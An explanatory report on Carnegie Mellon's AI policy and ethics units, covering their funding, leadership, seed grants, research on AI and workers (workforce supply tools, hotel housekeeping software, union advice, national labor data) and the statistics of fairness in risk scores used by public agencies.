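# Carnegie Mellon's policy and ethics centers and AI risk

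## The units, their funding and the people who run them

Carnegie Mellon University is a private research university in Pittsburgh, best known for computer science and robotics. Some people there build artificial intelligence, and a smaller number study how it affects workers, patients, families and voters, and advise governments on it. Those in the smaller group work in a few overlapping units. Heinz College teaches public policy and information systems. The Block Center for Technology and Society, part of Heinz College, pays for research on the social effects of technology and hosts the university's program on responsible AI. The law firm K&L Gates endowed an ethics initiative that bears its name. Federal money funds two other groups, the NSF AI Institute for Societal Decision Making (AI-SDM) and the AI Measurement Science and Engineering center (AIMSEC).

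The founders of these units were concerned with jobs, fairness and the quality of public decisions. It is harder to say whether that work also helps against an AI catastrophe, and the answer depends on how one defines terms that people in the field use loosely.

The units use "responsible AI" to mean building and using AI so that it is fair, reliable, transparent and accountable. For example, a child protection agency might use an algorithm to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate first. Doing this responsibly would mean checking whether the algorithm makes more errors about some groups of families than others, letting caseworkers see what a score is based on, and making a named person accountable for mistakes. This is also a high-stakes application because the result can change a family's life. Many uses of AI in health care, hiring and criminal justice are high-stakes too.

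Unlike the child welfare algorithm, which does one job, a general-purpose model does many and was not built for any one of them. People use ChatGPT, for example, to draft letters, fix computer code and ask about a rash.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or harm on a similar scale. For example, a model could coach someone with little training through making a pandemic pathogen. In *Responsible AI*, Carnegie Mellon's Block Center says it aims for AI that is "fair, transparent, and accountable", and that the projects it supports cover bias, accountability and governance. *Responsible AI* does not mention catastrophe, though a tool for holding developers to account could in principle also reduce catastrophic risk.

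### Heinz College and the Block Center

Heinz College is the oldest and largest of the units. The university opened it in 1968 as the School of Urban and Public Affairs and later renamed it for H. John Heinz III, a senator from Pennsylvania. Like other colleges of its kind, it is funded by tuition, grants and gifts. Its dean, Kirsten Martin, took office on July 1, 2025. She came from the University of Notre Dame, where she was a professor of technology ethics and directed the technology ethics center from 2021 to 2023, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kirsten Martin Appointed the H. John Heinz III Dean*. James Garrett, the provost, announced her selection to the university. Deans at American universities ordinarily report to the provost, who is the chief academic officer.

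The university announced the Block Center on February 22, 2018, and the center counts 2019 as its founding year. Its funding came from a $15 million lead gift from Keith Block, an alumnus and then a senior executive at the software company Salesforce, and his wife, Suzanne Kelley, an executive at Oracle. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Launches Block Center to Examine Societal Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes a plan to employ researchers who would develop policy recommendations to help more people share in the benefits of technological change. The center would focus first on the future of work.

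When Block made the gift, he sat on the Board of Trustees, which governs the university, and had long served on the advisory board of the Heinz College dean. Seven years later, when the center changed directors, the university's announcement included his praise for the outgoing one. The center studies the effects of technology, and Block, its main benefactor, made his career selling business software. Such ties are fairly common in American higher education, and the center's published rules for awarding research money give him no part in choosing projects. His ties are still relevant when the center takes up questions in which large software companies have a stake.

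In 2022 the Block Center added its Responsible AI initiative, which is university-wide and has support from the School of Computer Science. The initiative funds research, briefs policymakers and runs a course called "AI 101" for union members, journalists and government staff. The center states that the initiative "significantly influences policy", but this is its own assessment. Most published accounts of what these units have achieved come from the units or from the university's press office. Such accounts are good evidence for dates, names and sums of money, but much weaker evidence that a piece of advice changed anything.

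### The ethics initiative and the two federal partnerships

The K&L Gates Initiative in Ethics and Computational Technologies is older than the Block Center. K&L Gates, a law firm with roots in Pittsburgh, endowed the initiative with a $10 million gift in 2016. The philosopher Alex John London helps lead it and holds the K&L Gates professorship. The initiative funds faculty posts and meetings, including a gathering of experts in Washington on how to evaluate generative AI. It scheduled a full-day conference on AI in medicine for November 5, 2026, with the president of the Mayo Clinic's digital platform as keynote speaker. Carnegie Mellon University's *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* warns of "inflated expectations" and of doubts about the quality of the research.

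AI-SDM is a group led by Carnegie Mellon that builds AI to support decisions in public health and disasters. The National Science Foundation started it in 2023 with about $20 million over five years, more than the gift that founded the Block Center. Aarti Singh, a machine learning professor, directs it.

AIMSEC is a research partnership between the university and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes voluntary technical standards. It studies how to test AI systems. NIST provided $6 million for it in 2024.

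These units share people, which makes their boundaries hard to draw. London helps run the ethics initiative and advises the Block Center, whose first director also works with AIMSEC. A professor might hold a post in computer science, take a small grant from the Block Center and speak at an ethics initiative event, and each unit could fairly list the resulting paper among its achievements. Adding up the units' lists would therefore overstate the total.

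### How the seed fund turns money into research

Professors employed by other parts of the university do most of the research that carries the Block Center's name. The center gives them small grants from a seed fund for early-stage work, hoping that a larger funder will pay for the next stage.

Carnegie Mellon's Block Center opened its 2024–25 funding round with a *Call for Proposals* that invited applications from any department, encouraged junior faculty and people the center had not funded before, and let doctoral students apply alongside a faculty member. Applicants had until October 1 to send a proposal of three to four pages and a one-page budget. They had to state the question they would test, what was new about their data or methods, and how the work mattered for policy, if possible naming an organization that might want the findings. They also had to say who might fund the project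 afterwards.

The center's faculty leadership and staff then judged the proposals on scientific quality, fit with the center's priorities, the research team, the feasibility of the plan and budget, and the likelihood of further funding. They gave priority to interdisciplinary teams and teams with junior faculty. The NSF, by comparison, ordinarily sends proposals to outside experts. In-house review is quicker and probably sensible for grants this small, but it makes winning one weak evidence of how outside specialists would rate the idea.

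Teams could request up to $80,000, and past awards had averaged about $50,000. The money could pay for students, postdoctoral researchers, data, travel or a conference, but not faculty salaries, even over the summer. Teams had 12 months, with a short update due after six and a final report at the end. Such a grant might cover part of a doctoral student's year or pay the participants in a large online experiment, but a long study of how a policy works out needs other funding.

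The fund supported more than 50 projects between 2019 and 2024, according to the center's impact report for those years. Other tallies in the report differ, but the Block Center's running list, *Block Seed Fund Awards*, roughly supports that figure. It lists six current awards and more than fifty earlier ones. Some entries are later rounds of the same work, including three for research on automation in hotels and restaurants by Jodi Forlizzi, Sarah Fox and Chinmay Kulkarni. At the average award, 50 projects would have cost about $2.5 million, a sixth of the founding gift.

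In 2020, during the pandemic, the center funded twelve projects on a wide range of subjects. One team traced weak points in the medical mask supply chain after a shortage of elastic for ear loops had delayed at least 9 million masks. Another studied brain-monitoring equipment that works less well on patients with coarse, curly hair, and so may have biased decades of neurological data. A third developed statistical methods for auditing elections.

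Later rounds focus more on AI. At least four projects aim to make NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which is voluntary guidance for finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system, usable in practice. Norman Sadeh, for example, proposed to adapt methods that engineers already use to find privacy threats. A few projects are closer to what AI companies call safety work. Beibei Li planned to study whether more diverse teams find more problems in red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or do harm to find its weaknesses. Lorrie Cranor and colleagues proposed safety labels describing the risks and limits of generative AI products for ordinary users.

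Nearly all the entries on the list describe plans, usually with the phrase "This project will", and they seldom include findings. The list is a fair guide to the center's interests at a given time, but readers have to go to the papers for results.

### From Krishnan to Luca

Ramayya Krishnan, a professor of management science and information systems, was the founding faculty director. He was also dean of Heinz College when the gift arrived and still held that post in February 2023, when the center gained a full-time manager, executive director Steve Wray. Carnegie Mellon University's *Steve Wray Named Executive Director for CMU's Block Center* lists his duties as running operations, helping set strategy, tracking goals and widening the center's reach.

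Krishnan stepped down as director in July 2025, after more than five years. Carnegie Mellon University credited the center under his leadership with "shaping federal AI guidance" and informing workforce and labor policy. He was to continue with many of the center's projects and with AIMSEC. Martin became interim director the same month she became dean.

By September 28, 2026, the center had a permanent head, the economist Michael Luca. Crow (2026) introduced him in *Tech policy is at a crossroads, and CMU's new Block Center director*, published by Technical.ly, a news site that covers local technology business. Luca is a professor at Heinz College with a courtesy appointment in the machine learning department. He studies the economics of technology, particularly the design of online information environments, according to the Block Center's *About Us* page. Krishnan and Martin each ran the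 center while serving as dean, but under Luca the jobs are separate. Martin is now one of the center's six advisers, and the center remains part of her college.

Luca took over as calls to regulate AI were growing louder, but he did not use the occasion to back any particular law. He told Crow that whatever policymakers choose, society needs a clearer view of what a policy does once it takes effect, and he hopes the Block Center can provide it. In 2018 the university had promised a center that would write policy recommendations, but Luca, an empirical economist, emphasizes measuring what policies do. This method suits rules about hiring software or social media, where effects show up in data within a year or two. There is less data to draw on when the harm is rare or has never happened.

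Luca leads a small staff. The Block Center's *Our People* lists five people besides him: a senior associate director, a program manager who also coordinates policy work, two postdoctoral researchers and a master's student on a fellowship. None of them is an executive director, so the post that the university created or filled in 2023 has either lapsed or is vacant. The center also has advisers and 115 affiliates, most of whom have their main jobs elsewhere. The affiliates explain how such a small office can point to so much research, but they also make it hard to say which of that research would have happened without the center.

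In the 2024–25 call, the center sorted its work into three themes: the future of work, responsible AI, and "Seeding Societal Futures", which meant applied projects with communities in the Pittsburgh region. By the autumn of 2026, it presented its work mainly by format. The menu in the Block Center's *Tech Policy Forum* (2026) lists the seed fund, fellowships for public engagement and for students, research talks, academic conferences and policy forums in Washington. There is also a monthly student writing contest with a $250 prize.

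*Block Announces 2026-2027 Seed Fund Projects and Fellows* lists the newest grants from Carnegie Mellon's Block Center, and all six projects involve AI. John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann plan experiments with about 1,500 people on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Motahhare Eslami and Maarten Sap will study AI agents that act and communicate on a person's behalf. A third team will draft model ordinances for Pennsylvania communities that face new data centers. The other three projects cover AI advice to managers on moral choices, rural health care planning, and ways to measure who contributed what when people and AI work together.

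Several of these touch on the workplace, but none is designed to measure AI's effect on employment or wages. The center began with that subject, and its record on it is in the earlier grants and the work of the economists around Heinz College.

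## Research on jobs and workers

People connected with the Block Center study work in three ways. Some use federal data to estimate whether a region has the workers a new industry needs. Some interview workers whose jobs software has already changed, usually with a union's help. Others sit on expert committees that review other people's research. The center's founders wanted to know how technology would affect employment, but only the committee work addresses that question directly.

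### Estimating where workers could come from

A new chip factory needs a large workforce, sometimes in a place where nobody has made chips before. Christophe Combemale, an assistant research professor of engineering and public policy, leads the Workforce Supply Chains initiative with Ramayya Krishnan, the center's first director. Their team has built a tool that estimates whether a region could staff such a factory with people from other occupations.

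American employers were short of workers in early 2023. Job vacancies that January were 40 percent higher than at any point between 2000 and 2019, but the rate at which people quit their jobs was only 10 percent above its pre-pandemic peak. Combemale (2023), in *Tools for Regional Competitiveness to Meet an Era of Labor Scarcity*, took this as a sign that many workers were missing out on better jobs, either because they lacked the skills or because looking for work is costly and uncertain. The difficulty of looking for work probably affects people with low incomes most.

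In *Workforce Supply Chains*, Combemale, Krishnan and Wray describe a tool whose user begins by choosing the job to fill. The tool covers more than 1,000 occupations and accepts a custom list of skills for any other job. The skill descriptions follow O*NET, a public database built from surveys of workers about which skills, abilities and knowledge their occupation requires and how important each is. For new technologies, the researchers first model the production process to work out what labor it would need.

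The tool then looks for occupations whose workers already have most of the required skills. The user decides how close a match has to be. The tool then counts the people who hold those jobs in a metropolitan area, a state or the whole country. It also reports their demographics and current wages, which are useful because few people will retrain for a job that pays less.

Most people in that count will stay in their current occupations, so the tool also estimates how many change occupation in a year. It compares this estimate with the number of openings to calculate the shortage. The tool also lists the skills that the region's workers most often lack and flags cases where recruitment and training together would still leave jobs empty.

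According to figures published by Carnegie Mellon University, more than 46,000 people in the Pittsburgh area may have skills very similar to an electrician's, but fewer than 3,000 of them change occupation in a given year. Any one occupation tends to attract less than a tenth of those who switch, which would mean fewer than 300 new electricians a year. Including people whose skills match less closely, and who would need more training, raises the pool to over 130,000 and the number who change occupation each year to over 8,000. In both cases only about 6 percent of the pool switches each year, so training widens the pool without making people any more likely to change occupation.

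Suppose a building program in Pittsburgh needed 2,000 more electricians within two years. Even if a tenth of all movers went into electrical work, the close match would supply about 600 people and the looser one about 1,600. Local retraining would leave about 400 jobs unfilled even with the looser match, so the employer would have to recruit from elsewhere, build more slowly or redesign the work so that fewer tasks need an electrician. The real shortage would be worse, because an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years.

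Automation is another way to close a gap, but the university reports that it can make it harder to match workers to jobs. Combemale's earlier research on manufacturing suggests that automating production steps can raise demand for high and low skills at the expense of mid-level skills, while redesigning a product to combine several parts into one can have the opposite effect. A factory that automates may therefore need fewer people but have more trouble finding them among local workers with mid-level skills.

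Some of the matches are surprising. In a separate two-page summary, Combemale suggested that radiologic technologists, who operate medical imaging machines, might move into technical jobs in industry. He also called the tools a pilot, meant to guide deeper analysis, and said the team still had to check its measure of similarity against the moves that workers actually make. That check is essential, since two jobs can look alike in a skills survey even when workers almost never move between them, perhaps because of licensing, night shifts or a long commute.

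The team has since worked on the problem. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Workforce Supply Chains Initiative* describes a paper by Nikhil George, Combemale, Krishnan and Rahul Telang that uses a language model to measure how similar occupations are, based on the skills named in job advertisements, and uses résumés to track how people move between jobs. Another weakness is that the tool counts people by their present job, so it misses a trained welder who now drives a truck. It also cannot increase the number of workers, so a factory that hires from nearby manufacturers may leave those companies short of staff.

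The team's method had an obvious use in studying the federal CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip production. Companies had committed $231 billion to semiconductors and electronics. In the working paper *Build It and They Will Come* (2024), Elizaveta Gonchar, Combemale and Krishnan proposed a way to assess whether regional workforces could meet the resulting demand for labor.

Combemale found that training programs are often scattered among organizations that know little about one another. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, uses its human services records to find people who qualify for training and connect them with programs. Combemale also proposed that local bodies that distribute public money require applicants to predict how a new technology would change the skills they need.

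In 2022 the US Economic Development Administration awarded about $63 million to a coalition, the Southwestern Pennsylvania New Economy Collaborative, to expand robotics across 11 counties, including some money for training workers. If Combemale's proposal applied to such funding, a small manufacturer seeking help to buy a robot would have to say in advance who would run it and which jobs it would change. He also cautioned against focusing on the newest technology. Many makers of generic drugs, for example, have yet to adopt production methods that brand-name companies have used for years, and helping them catch up might bring more predictable gains.

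All of this assumes that the jobs exist and the workers are scarce, while people who worry about AI fear the reverse. The same data could also help people who lose their jobs see which other occupations they could move into. *When the Energy Transition Comes to Town* (Miles, Combemale and Karplus, 2023) examines a version of this problem in towns losing fossil fuel jobs. Residents want to know whether new jobs will come and whether they have the skills to fill them, but few towns can afford to find out. The university says that workers from declining occupations could quickly fill many jobs building and installing grid equipment. Whether office workers displaced by AI would have such options depends on how many occupations AI affects at once.

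### What hotel housekeepers said about their software

Jodi Forlizzi and Sarah Fox, who study how people use technology, have worked with UNITE HERE, the largest hospitality union in the United States, to examine changes that labor statistics can miss, such as a housekeeper keeping her job but finding it harder. The project received three rounds of seed funding from the Block Center and a grant from the National Science Foundation. The team began by reviewing 320 sources, and *Charting the Automation of Hospitality* (Spektor, Fox and colleagues, 2023) reported that there was little research on how automation software affects hotel workers.

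The main study is about an app that assigns rooms to housekeepers, which the researchers call UpKeep to keep the company and participants anonymous. Between 2020 and 2022 they spoke with 75 unionized housekeepers, all women. According to *Designing for Wellbeing* (Spektor, Fox and colleagues, 2023), 69 of them attended one of three 90-minute workshops, where they described their work before and after the app arrived. Five who knew the app well then joined individual design sessions. Each described what she wanted changed, the researchers mocked up her ideas on screen, and she came back to criticize the mockups.

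Before the app, housekeepers got a paper list in the morning and cleaned the rooms in whatever order suited them. Some changed all the linens first and then went back for the bathrooms. Most of the women in the study worked in hotels where the app now set the order, and it could send them to a distant room when a closer one needed cleaning. They also had to enter locations, start and stop times and extra requests. One woman said that front desk staff sometimes entered a request an hour late, so the app showed her as an hour behind on a job she had just received. Another was sent twice to the same room for the same request.

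The app helped housekeepers report missing linens and show that they had reached their contractual workload for the day. But it gave them no credit for much of what they did, such as bringing towels to a guest whose room was not on their list.

All five women in the design sessions wanted to choose the order of their rooms. A button to refuse extra rooms seemed promising at first, but the women said they could not realistically use it without risking their jobs, and that a refused room would only fall to a colleague. They preferred a short note from the supervisor explaining why the extra room was urgent, with a real option to refuse only when it meant overtime.

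The union recruited the participants, and most were already working to change their workplaces. They understood the software better than many housekeepers do and may have been more willing to criticize it. The study is good evidence of the ways such an app can add work, but not of how often it does so across the industry. A $75,000 Russell Sage Foundation grant is paying for interviews and a national survey that could help answer that question.

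In a later study, *Working Together*, Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2025) visited a West Coast hotel where the union had bargained over the app's settings. They spent three days there in May 2023 and interviewed 60 people, including housekeepers, managers and engineers. Housekeepers could change the order in which they cleaned rooms, and the researchers had not heard of managers using the app to discipline anyone. But workers often fell back on personal relationships to get things done, and some disliked creating requests that the app would assign to a colleague.

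Together, the two studies suggest that the settings matter a great deal, and the union UNITE HERE agrees. Carlos Aramayo, who leads its local in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, told a Senate committee that more than a hundred housekeepers had kept logs of their assignments (*Written Statement of UNITE HERE*, 2025). One had 11 rooms on two floors, and the app made her alternate between the floors four times and switch wings three times. Aramayo blamed the way managers set up the software. He was arguing for stronger bargaining rights and presumably picked a vivid example, but reporters heard similar complaints. In Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks*, a housekeeper said a device was directing her "like if you were a robot".

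There is much less evidence on the automatic bartender. The project poster *Preparing hospitality workers and workplaces for the future of automation* (Forlizzi, 2022) lists workshops on bartending machines with casino staff, along with others on housekeeping software and mobile ordering in stadiums. Workers reported heavier physical work, less time with guests and too little training. The poster gives no number of participants and combines the results for all three technologies, so readers can't tell which complaints were about the bartender. None of the four papers that NSF lists under the grant is about the bartender.

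The news article *In Las Vegas foodservice workers push back on spread of tech* (2023) describes machines at MGM casinos that mix a drink when a server presses a button. One worker said they had "pretty much eliminated a lot of our bartender positions there". If he is right, servers took on the work of making drinks and bartenders lost their jobs. This is more serious than anything the housekeepers described, but it rests on one worker's account, since MGM did not comment.

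Forlizzi presented the housekeeping findings to senators in October 2023 in her *Statement to the US Senate*. The research is harder to connect to the union's contract gains. Aramayo testified that language requiring employers to negotiate over new technology now covers more than two-thirds of UNITE HERE's members and has led to about a hundred agreements. But the union started its technology program in 2018, two years before the Carnegie Mellon workshops began. Marriott workers went on strike that year, partly over a housekeeping app, and Fortune reported that they won 165 days' notice of new technology. The workshops did not give the union the right to negotiate over technology, but they may have helped it decide what to ask for.

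### A framework for stage and film workers

The Block Center has also advised a union during contract talks. In early 2024 the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE), which represents crew members in theater, film and television, asked the center how AI would affect its members' jobs. Carnegie Mellon University says staff reviewed existing research, then set up faculty groups on technology, intellectual property and governance. The groups met several times with union leaders who worked on technology. They produced a framework for thinking about how AI could change different roles, which union leaders could use in negotiations.

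The university notes that IATSE reached an agreement with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers in August 2024, but it does not identify any clause that came from the framework. One provision prevents employers from requiring workers to write AI prompts in a way that displaces a covered employee. But Hollywood's writers and actors had won AI terms after long strikes in 2023, so IATSE had recent contracts to copy and an employer group that had already conceded the principle. The union asked for help and received it, but the available evidence does not establish that the framework made a difference. Showing that would require bargaining proposals from before and after the faculty's work, or a negotiator willing to say what changed.

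### The National Academies report and the labor data

Neither the supply tool nor the interviews can show whether AI is reducing employment across the economy. In November 2024, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, an expert study that Congress had requested. Tom Mitchell, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist affiliated with the Block Center, co-chaired the study committee with Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist.

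The committee described AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose effects would depend on what people built around it. It expected AI to keep improving but was unsure how fast. Large gains in productivity were possible, but companies would first have to train people and reorganize their work, which takes time. Workers would not necessarily share in those gains. The committee also expected AI to change which kinds of expertise employers pay for. AI might make a highly trained minority even more valuable and push other workers into worse jobs, or it might let people with less training do work that now requires a specialist. For instance, a nurse with a good diagnostic tool might take on some of a doctor's tasks.

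The report did not forecast how many jobs would disappear. This was prudent, but it makes the report hard to prove wrong, since most outcomes fit within its range. The committee's most practical advice was that agencies make more use of records held by private companies, because government surveys are slow and often too small to detect changes in a single occupation.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They compared young workers in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service, with those in less exposed occupations. After generative AI came into wide use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell by 13 percent relative to those in less exposed jobs, even after the researchers accounted for changes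 that affected whole companies. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them.

Other research from 2025 found little or no effect of AI on workers. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of occupations in the American workforce had changed only slightly faster since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 than during earlier technological shifts, and that the change had started before ChatGPT came out. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours, and found average effects on both close to zero.

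These results are compatible. People in their early twenties in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so a sharp drop among them would barely change a national measure. The ADP result is the more worrying of the two American findings because it concerns new hiring, which employers can cut without laying anyone off. But it is not conclusive, because technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and interest rates rose steeply at about the time ChatGPT appeared, which could also explain the drop. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found a similar pattern when they left technology companies out, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

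The age difference also fits what the National Academies committee wrote about expertise. A recent graduate mostly offers knowledge from books and courses, which a language model has too. Someone with 15 years of experience also knows, for example, which customer will complain and which part of the old software breaks. In *Written Testimony of Justin Heck*, Heck (2026) told senators in July that the debate over whether AI will assist or replace workers had neglected career pathways, the sequences of jobs through which people move up. Experienced workers start as beginners, so companies that stop hiring beginners may be short of experienced staff a decade later. The first employment figures would not show this shortage.

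Measured effects should also be kept separate from forecasts, which can be far larger. The Office of Senator Sanders' *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025) predicts that AI and automation could replace 81 percent of jobs moving freight and stock by hand and 40 percent of home health aide jobs.

### Whether past automation is a good guide

Much of the economics in this field comes from studies of machines and software that took over routine tasks. Programmers could write out the rules for processing a payroll, so a computer could do it, but nobody could write out the rules for managing a team or designing an advertisement. Jobs in the middle of the pay scale shrank as a share of employment, while those at the top and bottom grew. General-purpose models can draft a contract, analyze a budget or write a program from a short request, without anyone writing out the rules. Office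 workers moved into these kinds of tasks when earlier software took over the routine ones.

Workers used to escape automation by moving to tasks that machines could not do. They may have few such tasks left if AI can do most office work, including many of the new tasks that companies create. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled this possibility in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, wages can keep rising as long as some necessary tasks still require people, but they can collapse once machines can do everything. Whether unemployment on that scale could contribute to a wider catastrophe is a separate question.

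Economists who expect a milder outcome reply that companies won't necessarily automate a task just because they can. Laurence Ales, Combemale and Krishnan make this argument in a chapter on generative AI and the structure of tasks, written for the Workforce Supply Chains initiative. They examine how the structure of a job's tasks can help or hinder adoption, how different workers choose to use AI, and where displaced workers go. AI could write an insurance adjuster's reports, for example, but if she still has to inspect the damage and settle the claim, this may save only a few minutes. A company that can separate the writing from the rest of the job might need far fewer adjusters with the same model.

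Economists also point out that technology creates new work. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favors faster adoption of technology, argues in *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With in the US Senate* (2023) that job losses from AI will be "very manageable" and that automation is critical to raising wages.

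The point about adoption is persuasive for the next few years. Companies take time to reorganize, and the small average effects measured in 2025 are consistent with that. It is weaker as a long-run answer because a slow change can still be very large. The record of new job titles is reassuring only if people remain better or cheaper than AI at the new work, and no study of the years since 1940 can settle that. Data on people who lose office jobs to AI would help more. If most of them find work at similar pay within a year or two, that would suggest the older research still applies, but not if they move down the pay scale or compete for the same few jobs that AI cannot yet do.

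## Algorithms in public agencies, and advice to Pennsylvania

Public agencies that provide unemployment pay, food aid or housing usually have more cases than staff, and some use software to decide which cases to handle first. Carnegie Mellon researchers have studied such systems in criminal justice, schools, housing and child welfare. The university has also advised two Pennsylvania governors, one on reopening businesses during the pandemic and the other on the state's use of AI.

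### From old records to a decision

A risk score estimates how likely something is to happen to a person, such as another arrest or a child's removal from home. To build one, analysts collect several years of past cases with known outcomes. They fit a model to find which facts in the records, such as age or earlier arrests, tended to go with the outcome. Then they test it on later cases, because a model that fits the past may predict poorly once policies or people change. The agency converts the estimates to a simple scale, often 1 to 10 or 1 to 20, and may set a cutoff above which a case counts as high-risk. A judge or caseworker sees the score alongside the rest of the file and decides what to do.

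Algorithms can go wrong because an agency's records seldom contain the outcome it cares about. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but its data show only whether police caught someone. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, pointed out that American police had recently solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Some people with no recorded new offense have therefore probably reoffended without getting caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the data will exaggerate that group's risk, and testing a risk score on the same data won't reveal the error.

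Records also cover some people better than others. County files include treatment at a public clinic but not therapy that a family pays for privately. Even a good score can lead to a bad decision if a rushed caseworker misreads it or follows it when the facts of the case contradict it.

### Why two reasonable tests of fairness conflict

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica analyzed scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants labeled high-risk went on to reoffend.

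Both descriptions of the data were correct. Chouldechova, a statistician then at Heinz College, proved that a score could not have passed both tests in that population unless it missed a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in the other. Her proof uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend.
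- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool labels high-risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend. The tool misses some of them and correctly labels pN × (1−FNR) as high-risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 0.6, for instance, six labels in ten are right and four are wrong, so there are two wrong labels for every three right ones. The number of wrong labels is therefore pN × (1−FNR) × (1−PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1−p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

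FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the only part of the formula that can differ is p/(1−p), which grows with the base rate. The group that reoffends more often must then have the higher false positive rate. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 for two groups of 1,200 people, with base rates of 50 and 40 percent:

| | Group A | Group B |
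|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| People who reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Of these, labeled high-risk | 390 | 312 |
| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| Of these, labeled high-risk | 260 | 208 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

A high-risk label is correct 60 percent of the time in both groups, and the tool misses 35 percent of reoffenders in both. But people in group A who will not reoffend are 50 percent more likely to get the label than people in group B who will not reoffend. If the label added a year to a sentence, people in group A who would not have reoffended would serve about seven and a half weeks more, on average, than those in group B.

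The Broward County data covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, with base rates of 51 and 39 percent, so the example is close to the real case. Longer criminal records did not fully explain the gap in false positives. Chouldechova found that after adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a wrong high-risk label were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

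Under the theorem, a tool cannot have equal PPV, false negative rates and false positive rates across groups whose base rates differ, unless it never labels anyone high-risk by mistake. No real tool meets that condition. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a closely related result at about the same time.

An agency can still equalize any two of the three. In the example, it could lower group A's false positive rate to 29 percent and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the tool would miss 57 percent of group A's reoffenders. Or it could equalize both error rates and accept different PPVs. With a false positive rate of 29 percent and a false negative rate of 35 percent in both groups, a high-risk label would be right 69 percent of the time in group A and 60 percent in group B. Chouldechova thought letting the PPV differ might be the best course in some cases, and calculated that even a small difference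 in PPV allows a wide range of error rates.

The theorem's formula only relates counts of right and wrong labels, so it applies equally to a judge who sorts defendants into dangerous and safe without a computer. It is therefore not a reason to prefer human judgment over scores. An agency also can't use it to decide which kind of error matters most, because that depends on what happens to the people who get the label.

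### When fairness costs little

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) tested whether making a model fairer would make it noticeably less accurate, as many researchers had assumed. It used four problems in which an organization could help only some of the people or places that needed it. Three came from work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from the charity DonorsChoose so that others could repeat the analysis. Rayid Ghani, who has posts in both Heinz College and the machine learning department, later testified to the Senate about how governments should buy AI.

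| Problem | Size of data set | Base rate | Places available | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Johnson County, Kansas | 61,192 people | 12% | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | 4,593 properties | 43% | 500 | Neighborhood income |
| Preventing school dropout, El Salvador | 801,242 students | 25% | 10,000 | Age for grade |
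| Help for classroom funding appeals, DonorsChoose | 210,310 projects | 24% | 1,000 | School poverty |

The researchers measured accuracy as precision, the share of people on the list who had the problem. They measured fairness by recall, the share of people with the problem who made the list (1−FNR). They wanted recall to be equal across groups because the main harm in a program that offers help is missing someone who needs it.

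In the Kansas data, the unadjusted models' recall, the share of people at risk of jail whom they identified, was 40 to 100 percent higher for white people than for Black people. The researchers then gave each group its own cutoff, chosen on earlier data to equalize recall while keeping the list the same length, and tested the cutoffs on later data. The gaps between groups shrank substantially in all four problems, and average precision changed by less than one percentage point in each.

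Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the shortage of places helps explain this. Suppose the Kansas program replaced 40 of the 500 people on its list to equalize recall. If the people removed had a 55 percent chance of going to jail and the people added had a 50 percent chance, the list would include two fewer people who would go to jail, lowering precision by 0.4 percentage points. The loss is small because people just above and just below a high cutoff have similar risks. A program with room for many more people would have to go further down the ranking, where equalizing recall might take larger changes and reduce precision more. The loss could also be larger if the records predicted outcomes much less well for one group.

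This result is compatible with Chouldechova's theorem that three measures cannot all be equal across groups. Ghani and his colleagues equalized only one of them, recall, and left the PPV and false positive rate free to differ between groups. The accuracy they preserved was the precision of the whole list, which can stay the same while precision rises in one group and falls in another.

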